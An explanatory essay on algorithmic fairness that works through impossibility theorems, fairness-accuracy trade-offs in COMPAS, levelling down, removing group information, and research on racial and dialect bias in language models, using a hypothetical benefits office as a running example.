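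Hedden's coin example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair. They can still be evidence of unfairness, which is Hellman's weaker claim, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive. The two cases also have different histories. Group B's overpayment rate is higher because employers treated its members unjustly, whereas nobody did anything to the people in the second room. A gap in error rates can alert the office to such an injustice, even though it can't show whether the office's own rule is justified.

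### Settling for nearly equal rates

One practical reply to the theorem is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small differences between groups in the false positive rate, the miss rate and precision. They used five real datasets, which covered school exams, loans, diabetes and American census questions. An optimization program searched for a set of people to flag that kept all three differences small without lowering precision, which the researchers had capped at 70%. It found one for 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and protected characteristic.

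Solutions were easier to find when the base rates were similar and close to 50%. In the American data on travel time to work, the largest difference in base rates between racial groups was 20.6 percentage points, but solutions existed when the program flagged anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. In the Ukrainian results for a German exam, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no solution existed. Grouping people by both race and sex, instead of by one characteristic, usually makes the differences in base rates larger and so leaves fewer solutions.

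The benefits office's base rates of 10% and 20% are among the harder cases, but it can still keep the differences between the groups within five percentage points. Suppose the model for group A stays as it was, with a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 40%. In group B, the office now flags 400 people instead of 480, and 220 of those 400 were overpaid. Group B's precision is then 55%, its miss rate 45% and its false positive rate 11.25%, all within five points of group A's rates.

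However, a correctly paid claimant in group B is still about 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. A five-point difference is small between precisions of 50% and 55%, but large when group A's false positive rate is only 6.7%. Whoever sets the margin should therefore look at ratios as well as differences.

These results are compatible with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Bell and colleagues add that conditions like these can be nearly satisfied together in more cases than many researchers had assumed. But their program had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to flag, so they proved that suitable selections exist without showing how to make them before the outcomes are known.

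Finding such a model is a separate problem. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that adjusts a model's outputs after training and seeks the best compromise between equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision. In the paper's experiments, the method improved all three with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites other work in which better-designed inputs reduced the conflict.

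### Changing the base rates or the stakes

Green objects that both sides of the COMPAS dispute looked only at the moment of decision. Even a perfect predictor, which satisfies every condition of the theorem, could make an injustice worse. If past and present discrimination has put more Black defendants at high risk of reoffending, a perfect predictor will identify them correctly, and courts will detain a larger share of Black defendants. Detention takes away people's freedom, makes a conviction more likely and reduces their chances of employment afterwards.

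Green proposes two kinds of reform, using American university admissions as an example. Black and white applicants have had unequal schooling, so admitting everyone by the same standard reproduces that inequality, while using different standards causes bitter disputes. A government could distribute school resources more fairly, so that the groups would differ less before anyone applies. It could also make it easier to live comfortably without a degree, so that a rejection would do less harm.

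For the benefits office, the first kind of reform would be to make reporting easier for people with irregular wages. If that brought group B's overpayment rate down to 10%, the theorem would no longer prevent the office from equalizing all the rates. The second kind, such as sending reminders and offers of help, would leave the conflict in place but make it matter much less.

Green's argument is a good reason not to treat base rates as natural facts. But the office still has to choose a measure now, because it must decide whom to investigate this year, and unequal schooling or employment may take decades to correct. The argument is also consistent with the theorem, since equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions.

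### The cost of fairness in criminal justice

Some researchers think that equalizing error rates or selection rates makes decisions less effective. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that to prevent as much crime as possible with a given number of detentions, a court should detain everyone above a single risk threshold. If the court uses different thresholds to equalize the groups' rates, it will release some people who are more dangerous than others it detains.

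Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, challenge this argument with the data that ProPublica published. They analysed 60,789 COMPAS scores and estimated that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but their table of variables, which includes age, sex, marital status and legal status, has no count of previous arrests. Part of the difference may therefore reflect people's criminal records.

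Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a standard model on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to get a high-risk rating from COMPAS, and 2.66 times as likely to get one from the new model. They conclude that programs like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. However, the data used in the experiment contain the scores COMPAS produced, not the records Northpointe used to build it. The experiment shows that a model imitating COMPAS can exaggerate its disparities, but this is weaker evidence that COMPAS itself amplified the bias in its training data.

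To test the cost of fairness, they adjusted models to bring either the selection rates or the error rates of Black people and everyone else closer together. They checked the predictions against later arrests for 1,244 people. Adding up the results for both groups gives these totals:

| | Before adjusting selection rates | After | Before adjusting error rates | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 923 | 820 | 952 | 944 |
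| Labelled high risk, no new arrest | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Labelled low risk, new arrest | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |

The model with nearly equal selection rates achieved them by labelling 1,221 of the 1,244 people low risk. It wrongly labelled hardly anyone high risk, but it was of little use for distinguishing between people.

Adjusting the error rates reduced accuracy much less, from 76.5% to 75.9%. After the adjustment, the model mistakenly labelled 102 fewer people high risk, but it labelled 110 more people low risk whom the police later arrested. Whether this is worse depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a new offence. The error rates remained unequal. Among people without a new arrest, the model labelled 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others high risk, compared with 26.7% and 10.1% before.

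Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that even the larger loss of accuracy need not endanger the public, because courts want to predict violent crime but COMPAS predicts arrests. This mismatch is a form of label bias. In figures they cite, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. If such disparities lead a model to overstate Black defendants' risk, lowering their scores may bring its predictions closer to the truth.

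The argument is sound, since an error in predicting arrests isn't always an error in predicting crime. But as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, it justifies only a correction about as large as the bias in the arrests. Equalizing the selection rates seems to have overcorrected. Among people who were not Black, the number whom the model labelled low risk but who were arrested again rose from 124 to 171, and police bias against Black people can't justify changing those predictions.

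The dispute also affects how the theorem applies to COMPAS. If Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate and only their arrest rates differ, a score for reoffending could in principle satisfy all the measures at once. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit significantly more crime. Green thinks the groups differ by more than biased policing can explain, and attributes the difference to oppression. Arrest records can't settle the question because they omit crimes that police never recorded.

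## Unequal errors from scarce data, hard cases and limited models

The benefits office could avoid conflicts between fairness measures by choosing just one, such as the share of wrong predictions in each group. Even if it also trained its model on accurate records, the predictions might be wrong more often for group B than for group A. Whether the office can close that gap depends on what causes the errors.

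### Three parts of an error gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's errors into noise, bias and variance. Imagine that the office draws many training samples and fits a model to each. For any kind of claimant, the typical prediction is the one that most of these models make. "Bias" here is close to estimator bias and doesn't imply unfairness. With invented figures for the office, the split might look like this:

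| Part | Meaning | Group A | Group B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible rule makes with the recorded facts | 2% | 10% | Record more facts about each person |
| Bias | Extra errors where the typical prediction differs from the best rule's | 1% | 3% | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Extra errors because one sample's model differs from the typical one | 1% | 5% | Collect more examples, especially from group B |
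| Total | | 4% | 18% | |

The gap of 14 percentage points is the sum of the differences in noise (8), bias (2) and variance (4). The parts can simply be added for squared errors. For yes/no predictions, Chen and colleagues weight them, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a prediction that differs from it by chance is right.

The researchers tested this on the Adult census data about incomes. Their random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, received no information about sex, but it missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in miss rates by 40%. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and 8 points in false positive rates. As they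 acknowledge, these projections are uncertain because they extend far beyond the data.

More examples would therefore help, but probably not enough. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. The researchers suggest that more detailed job categories might narrow the gap.

The best remedy differed between their other two experiments. In one, a model predicted readers' ratings of books from the text of their reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those books and 0.224 for books by men. Adding more reviews of books by women seemed able to remove the gap. In the other, a model used clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups,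 and more records of the same kind did not seem to help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding other information, such as laboratory results. Having less data on a group also did not reliably mean worse predictions for it, since Hispanic patients, about 3% of the total, had the lowest error of any group.

### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose the office removes all the bias and variance, leaving only noise. Its model now makes errors for 10% of group B and 2% of group A. Since group B makes up 20% of claimants, the average error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The office can't reduce group B's errors any further with the facts it has, so it can equalize the two rates only by raising group A's to at least 10%. At 10%, the model makes 1,000 wrong predictions instead of 360, and all 640 extra errors concern people in group A.

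Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, turns this into a theorem, one of three that the paper published in June. Let p be the harder group's share of the population, e its error rate and m the lowest error rate possible for it. Let r be everyone else's error rate divided by e, so that r = 1 means equal errors. Then

average error = p × e + (1 − p) × r × e

Since e can't be less than m,

average error ≥ m × [p + (1 − p) × r]

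With equal errors, the right-hand side is m, here 10%. With r = 0.2, it is 3.6%, the lowest average error the office can achieve. Than's published bound is slightly looser but uses the same reasoning. That reasoning works for any loss that can't be negative, not only for wrong predictions, and it applies to every population and every rule, not just the worst case.

Than's summary of the theorem, that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", goes too far. If the lowest possible error were 10% in both groups, the best rule would already treat them equally, and the office would not have to trade accuracy for fairness. The lowest possible error also depends on what the office records, so better information about irregular wages could reduce group B's 10%.

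Whether the theorem applies also depends on the choice of cost, because it requires even the best rule to have some cost. Than lists the miss rate among the costs that the framework covers, but an office that cared only about misses could flag everyone, which would give both groups a miss rate of zero. That policy would be terrible because of its false positives, which the miss rate doesn't count.

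The two groups' errors enter the same average, but the office can change its predictions for group A and leave those for group B alone, so the 640 extra errors don't help group B. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show what Than also writes, that when one group is harder to predict, nobody can improve outcomes for one group without affecting the other.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means making some people worse off for the sake of equality, without making anyone better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1991), in the lecture *Equality or Priority?*, used it to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds that view has to accept that levelling down makes the world better in one respect, which most people find hard to believe.

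Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends equality, accepts this consequence and argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, Temkin agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair. He doesn't favour blinding anyone, since fairness isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) thought this kind of reply was not enough, because a theory can reach the right verdict overall and still be implausible about which facts make an outcome better.

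Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the case of the benefits office, this view would support spending money on better records for group B before improving anything for group A, but it would give no reason to make 640 extra mistakes about group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down, making groups more equal by worsening results for the better-served group, though few developers intend this. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 60% of the future cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The developer can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which might raise the first figure to 70% but would also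 lead to more unnecessary scans. The developer could close the rest of the gap in the same way, but the model loses less accuracy if uncertain white patients are reclassified as low risk until the model finds only 70% of their cancers too. A program that looks for the most accurate model with equal rates will therefore tend to make both kinds of change.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. In both, the groups became more equal partly because results for the better-served group got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods for image recognition did more damage, narrowing the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. Developers can easily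 overlook this because they usually report only the size of the gap, not each group's own rate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital could require the model to find at least 80% of cancers in every group, and accept more false alarms where necessary. It would then not miss any cancers just to equalize the groups' detection rates. However, no minimum can push group B's overall error below 10% with the existing records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly combines equality with a baseline for each group that its results may not fall below.

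Another option, from *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), is to measure how far a model moves each group from a starting point towards the best result possible for that group, and to maximize the smaller of these improvements. By this standard, the office's error rates of 2% and 10% are equally good, because each group gets all the improvement available. This is reasonable if group B's cases are simply harder, but less so if they are harder because the office designed its forms for people with steady jobs.

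The objection to levelling down doesn't apply when the groups compete for something scarce. If the office moves staff from checking group A's files to checking group B's, errors may rise for group A and fall for group B. The office can defend this redistribution by pointing to the people it helps.

### Does scarce data make disparity unavoidable?

In a theorem about learning from samples, Than makes the bolder claim that finite data lead to disparity even when the records contain no mistakes and a perfect rule exists. The theorem again uses the ratio r, the error rate in the rest of the population divided by the error rate in a chosen group. If the chosen group's error rate is below some small number c, c replaces it so that the ratio can't become infinite. Than proves that for any learning method and any sample size, there is a population in which r is at least 1/4 on average.

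This doesn't show that disparity is unavoidable, because equal errors give r = 1, which is above 1/4. To show that, a theorem would have to keep r away from 1, but this one only keeps the average of r away from 0. For example, a model that tosses a coin for every claimant is wrong half the time in both groups, so r is exactly 1 in every population, provided that c is no more than 1/2. The coin is useless for finding overpayments, but it satisfies the theorem with no disparity.

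The proof also concerns a different problem from the one Than describes. Suppose the office has 1,000 files. The proof assumes that everyone in the chosen group has been paid correctly. It divides everyone else into at least 2,000 equally common kinds of claimant, with a coin toss determining whether each kind is overpaid. The files cover at most 1,000 kinds, so at least half the kinds appear in no file, and any prediction about those has an even chance of being wrong. The average error outside the chosen group is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

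The chosen group is therefore the easy one, and the errors that the proof guarantees are in the rest of the population. Than attributes the result to small groups being harder to learn about. They often are, as the book reviews suggest, but this theorem isn't evidence for that.

The construction does support the narrower conclusion that, in that population, a model that classifies everyone in the easy group correctly will still misclassify, on average, a quarter or more of the others. It could equalize the errors only by misclassifying people it could have classified correctly, which is levelling down again. But this is a worst case because, as in the classical no-free-lunch theorem, the outcomes follow no pattern, so what the office learns about one kind of claimant doesn't help it with the next kind.

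Than further concludes that strict fairness may require exponentially many examples. The argument rests on this bound for the least favourable population:

average error ≥ (1 − p) / 4 × c

Than lets c shrink slowly as the sample grows, to keep the fairness requirement strict, and infers that the error must shrink slowly as well. But c appears only in the definition of the ratio, so changing it doesn't change any model's errors. Setting c to 1 gives the strongest version of the bound. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the average error in the least favourable case is then at least 20%, however many files the office has and whether or not fairness is required. The bound shows how hard it is to learn outcomes that have no pattern, not that fairness increases error.

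### Models too simple for one group

Than's remaining theorem concerns models that can't represent the right rule. Suppose the office considers only rules of the form "flag everyone who missed at least k reports". In group A, 10% of claimants missed one report, all of them were overpaid, and nobody missed both reports. In group B, 20% missed one report and were overpaid. Another 10% missed both because they were away doing seasonal work, but the office had already stopped their payments, so it hadn't overpaid them.

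The best rule of this form flags everyone who missed at least one report. It makes no mistakes about group A but wrongly flags 10% of group B. Every other value of k is worse for group B. More files wouldn't help, because none of the permitted rules can separate people who missed one report from people who missed two.

The inequality is the same as before, except that m is now the lowest error any permitted model can achieve for the harder group. Like the theorem about hard cases, it holds for every population. But this limit comes from the developer's choice of model. If the office allows the rule "flag everyone who missed exactly one report", the errors disappear in both groups.

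In Chen and colleagues' terms, the richer model removes bias. It may also add variance, because choosing well among more possible rules takes more examples. But it can't remove noise. If some of the seasonal workers had been overpaid and nothing in the files distinguished them from the rest, even the most flexible model would misclassify some seasonal workers.

### Erasing demographic information

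Some developers try to close gaps between groups by preventing a model from detecting who belongs to which group. Deleting race or sex from the inputs isn't enough, because a network can often infer them from other data, including chest X-rays. A stronger method trains the network so that its internal representation of people looks the same for every group. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, September 2026) shows that this method can create new bias.

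The mathematical reason is simple. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, and the predictions depend only on them, the model must flag the same share of each group. Suppose it flags 15% of each. Only 10% of group A have been overpaid, so it must wrongly flag at least 5% of group A. In group B 20% have been overpaid, so it must miss at least 5% of the group. In general,

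error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between their base rates

The developer could instead hide group membership only among people with the same outcome, so that overpaid claimants look alike across groups, as do correctly paid ones. This equalizes the error rates, but the scores then generally can't be calibrated in both groups. It can also hide real differences. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the network has to represent severe cases in that group and mild cases in the other the same way.

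Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five tabular datasets and two tasks from the CheXpert X-ray collection. To make the base rates differ more, they removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Data | Error-rate gap, ordinary model | Group hidden from the whole model | Group hidden within each outcome | Precision gap, ordinary model | Group hidden from the whole model |
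|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 40 | 8 | 18 | 49 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 | 27 | 63 |
| Communities and Crime | 20 | 28 | 28 | 50 | 71 |
| Taiwan credit | 8 | 14 | 1 | 19 | 28 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 | 23 | 33 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 17 |

Hiding the group from the whole model widened the precision gap in all seven cases and the error-rate gap in four. On the Dutch census data, it also reduced the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks records, from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding the group within each outcome left the AUC almost unchanged and narrowed the error-rate gap in every case except Communities and Crime, where one relevant subgroup had fewer than 80 records.

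The error-rate gap shrank for COMPAS and the X-rays, so removing group information doesn't always backfire. None of the methods removed it completely. Even when the researchers tried to hide the group from the whole model, other programs could still partly infer it, most reliably from the X-ray models. The researchers suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from such methods because the methods hadn't erased everything. They recommend that a model carry only as much information about groups as it needs to predict well, and it may need some.

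### Less biased models inside ordinary ones

*Bias In, Bias Out? Finding Unbiased Subnetworks in Vanilla Models* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, March 2026) instead removes parts of an ordinarily trained model, looking for a smaller network within it that relies less on a misleading shortcut. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, hair colour is strongly associated with gender, so a network meant to recognize hair colour may rely on gender.

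The BISE method leaves the network's weights unchanged and attaches an on/off switch to each neuron or filter. It then learns which switches to turn off. It gives extra weight to the rare examples that contradict the shortcut, and penalizes the network if a second classifier can still detect the shortcut feature in the network's internal representation.

On the celebrity photographs, accuracy on balanced test data rose from 76.5% to 89.7%, even though BISE had removed about two thirds of the network. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the shortcut is any mention of a sensitive characteristic, accuracy on the group of comments classified least accurately rose from 59.6% to 80.4%. It rose to 67.9% when separate validation data was not used to choose the best set of switches.

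Hooker's warning that shrinking a network can harm rare groups still applies to ordinary methods. When the researchers removed the filters with the smallest weights, the network never did better than the original. Choosing which parts to remove with the rare examples in mind did help.

These results are compatible with those of Parikh and colleagues. BISE is designed for test data in which the shortcut feature has no connection with the right answer, so the base rates don't differ and the network can ignore the feature without losing useful information. The benefits office's groups, however, have different overpayment rates, so a model that removed every trace of group membership would have to make extra errors.

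BISE also works poorly when several shortcuts interact. One test used handwritten digits on two-coloured backgrounds, where each colour was a misleading clue to the digit. The original network recognized only 5.2% of the digits that contradicted both clues. The smaller network recognized 7.7%, and further training raised this to 13.7%. BISE can succeed only if the original network already contains a part that works without the shortcut.

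## Whether language models must absorb human prejudice

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and some of that text is prejudiced. Some researchers conclude that the models must be prejudiced too. If they are right, the prejudice would remain even if developers had unlimited text and every group were equally easy to predict.

### Learning from neighbouring words

A language model is a learned model that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train it by showing it the beginning of a text and adjusting its settings so that the actual next word becomes more probable. In this way it learns which words tend to occur together. Suppose someone took 1,000 uses of each of three words and counted how often two other words appeared nearby (the figures are invented):

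| | Near "hospital" | Near "she" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60 | 90 |
| surgeon | 70 | 20 |
| plumber | 1 | 10 |

In the first column, "nurse" is close to "surgeon" and far from "plumber", which is part of knowing what a nurse is. In the second column, nurses and surgeons differ by sex. Both columns contain the same kind of count, and there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which column reflects the meaning of a word and which reflects who does which job.

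In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan tested whether word vectors contain human prejudices. They used GloVe, a published collection that represents each of 2.2 million words as a list of 300 numbers. GloVe's developers derived these lists from 840 billion words of web text.

The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. People are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Instead of speed, the researchers measured how nearly two words' lists of numbers point in the same direction. For each word,

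association = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

The effect size is the difference between the average associations of two sets of words, divided by the standard deviation across both sets. It can't exceed 2.

| Words compared | Associated with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.53 |
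| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family words | 1.81 |
| Male / female terms | Science / arts words | 1.24 |

The method also recovered facts. For 50 occupations, how strongly each job's name was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with women's share of that job in American statistics.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that prejudice and ordinary meaning come from the same patterns in language, and wrote that "bias is meaning". In their view, identifying harmful associations requires knowledge of the society. They were therefore sceptical of removing prejudice from word vectors. A program that judges job applicants shouldn't use the link between occupations and sex, but a historian studying old job advertisements might need it. The researchers preferred to leave the associations in place and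 control how a system acts on them.

The results include two kinds of undesirable association. The link between "nurse" and "she" reflects a fact about employment, because most American nurses are women. The link between African American names and unpleasant words reflects how people write, and is not evidence about anyone who has such a name.

Princeton CITP's blog post announcing the research, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, states that AI trained on language will inevitably absorb these biases. The experiment shows that GloVe absorbed them, and the researchers got similar results from a second set of vectors based on news articles, but neither result shows that every method must absorb biases from every text. The researchers recommended choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. When the journal *Science* published the work in 2017, the title no longer contained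 the word "necessarily".

### Resnik's argument

The computational linguist Philip Resnik gives a fuller argument for inevitability. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, a position paper that the journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted in 2025, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible.
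2. Human text reflects what is in people's minds, including their prejudices, so a close match will capture those too.
3. The training gives the model no basis for distinguishing definitions, acceptable generalizations and unacceptable ones.
4. Later training on human preferences can't reliably remove the prejudice, because developers keep the adjusted model close to the original.

Therefore harmful biases are inevitable in large language models as developers now design them.

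Resnik illustrates the third premise with three true statements about nurses. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. Nurses are likely to wear blue at work, which could change but is harmless to use as a clue. Nurses are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a guest at a party should not assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Text supports all three statements in the same way, through word frequency.

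Training rewards the third kind of knowledge through the loss function. A language model's loss is usually −ln(probability it gave to the actual next word), averaged over the text. If "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once, a model that gives "she" a probability of 90% and "he" 10% has an average loss of 0.33 on that word. A model that gives each pronoun 50% has a loss of 0.69, so training pushes it towards 90% for "she".

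Resnik limits his conclusion to models that learn by prediction from huge, unselected collections of text. He doesn't think everything that learns from language must be prejudiced. A system might, for example, store a word's stable meaning separately from what people happen to say about it, and nothing in the stable meaning of "nurse" concerns gender. He proposes this as a research direction and hasn't built such a system.

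He also suggests defining harmful bias by how much a model's outputs would differ if it lacked information it ought not to use, such as race. The printed formula takes the inverse of that difference, so a model that ignored race completely would get the worst score. His argument doesn't depend on the formula, and the difference itself is a useful measure. Auditors estimate something similar when they change only the name on a job application.

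The first two premises are well supported, at least for the initial training. The third and fourth are harder to judge, and depend on how finished models behave.

### Whether a model can tell a stereotype from a definition

Text contains more information than which words appear near each other. Writers treat "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" as a puzzle and "a nurse who wore a suit" as unremarkable. Many also explain what is wrong with stereotypes. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn something about which generalizations people object to.

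Resnik addresses a version of this objection. He accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but denies that its answer shows what influences its other outputs. He admits he has no proof that models fail to learn the distinction, but says that anyone who thinks they do learn it needs a convincing counter-argument or evidence beyond the model's answers to direct questions.

Word-association tests are one way to check a language model for prejudice indirectly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a list of words such as "office" and "wedding" and told them to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings, plus the share of Ben's that concern the office, minus 1. A random assignment scores about 0, and a completely stereotyped one scores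 1.

One study tested eight models and found consistent associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. On a standard test of open prejudice, GPT-4 had answered that it lacked information for 98% of the questions where that was the right answer. But in one word-association test it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between open and indirect tests in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

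A high score can have more than one explanation. The prompt offers no neutral answer, so a model that merely recognizes a stereotype may reproduce it. "Black" and "white" are also colours with their own associations, and the bias was weaker when the test used African names. Bai and colleagues say they wouldn't necessarily want a model to score zero, because it might then be unable to recognize stereotypes.

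Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used the test in a way that bears more directly on the third premise. They ran it for 15 of the stereotypes on models from four companies, with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
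|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The next test used words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with positive or negative words, as "cause" does with "damage" and "restore" does with "peace". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models.

In GPT and Claude, then, reasoning weakened the associations that people condemn but did not change harmless ones from the same kind of text. This suggests that the finished models have some way to tell them apart. The comparison is cleaner for Claude, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, whereas for GPT they compared two different models.

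However, Apsel and Jones suspect that the models acquired this distinction when developers later trained them to follow certain values. If so, Resnik could still be right about the initial training. The results for Gemini and Llama also show that reasoning alone isn't enough. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a lower score on this test may not mean less prejudice elsewhere.

Models vary in how well they recognize their own bias. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 largely failed to notice the bias in its answers when asked to check them. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when prompted to reconsider.

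### What training on human preferences changes

After the initial training, developers usually ask people to compare a model's answers. They fit a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. But a language model that pursued high scores alone could end up producing gibberish that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

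objective = average preference score − β × distance from the original model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Resnik's fourth premise is about this penalty, which also protects the useful things the model has learned.

A simple calculation shows how far the penalty protects prejudice. If training finds the best possible solution to this objective, then

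new odds of "she" against "he" = old odds × e^((score of "she" − score of "he") / β)

In the nurse example, the old odds are 9 to 1. They become 1 to 1 if the answer with "he" scores about 2.2 × β more than the answer with "she". The penalty therefore makes a prejudice harder to remove, but not permanent. If the two answers get the same score, the odds stay at 9 to 1. In this idealized case, preference training can correct a prejudice if answers that reflect it score lower, but it leaves other prejudices unchanged.

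Prejudice against dialects is a good test because raters may not think to look for it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, which has its own grammatical rules. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, and unpaired tweets in both varieties. They asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about the people who wrote the tweets, without mentioning race.

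In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for dialect speakers and 22.8% of the time for standard speakers. They also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs than standard speakers.

The researchers then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, whose developers had added preference training. They rated the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect revealed the group, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, which do not differ significantly. Hofmann and colleagues note that the common datasets for preference training contained no examples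 that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The formula predicts this pattern, although comparing two models can't rule out other causes.

Newer models still show this prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes/no questions about short texts. Fifteen pairs of short introductions differed only in dialect. Every model was less likely to label the dialect version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and its writer hireable, by an average of 31 points.

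Those figures may overstate the gap for ordinary writing. Törnberg made the dialect versions by systematically inserting dialect features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of such features strengthens the stereotypes. A judgement about "professional" tone might also accurately predict how employers would react, but that wouldn't help an applicant whom the model rated less hireable because of it.

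Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between dialects were larger when a model received both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking applicants. They grew further when the prompt named the dialects, so the bias also occurs when group membership is explicit.

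The researchers also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gaps for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. Training can apparently reduce dialect prejudice, but a correction for one kind of question may not work for another.

Models also tend to write in standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave higher probabilities to standard continuations, even after a passage in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, however, Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63% of the time. Models may prefer standard English partly because they have more of it to learn from, so this preference is weaker evidence of prejudice than a judgement about the writer's intelligence.

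### Whether an association must affect a decision

People often know a stereotype without acting on it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people's scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how well they cooperated. They suggest building AI systems that likewise follow explicit rules against acting on prejudice.

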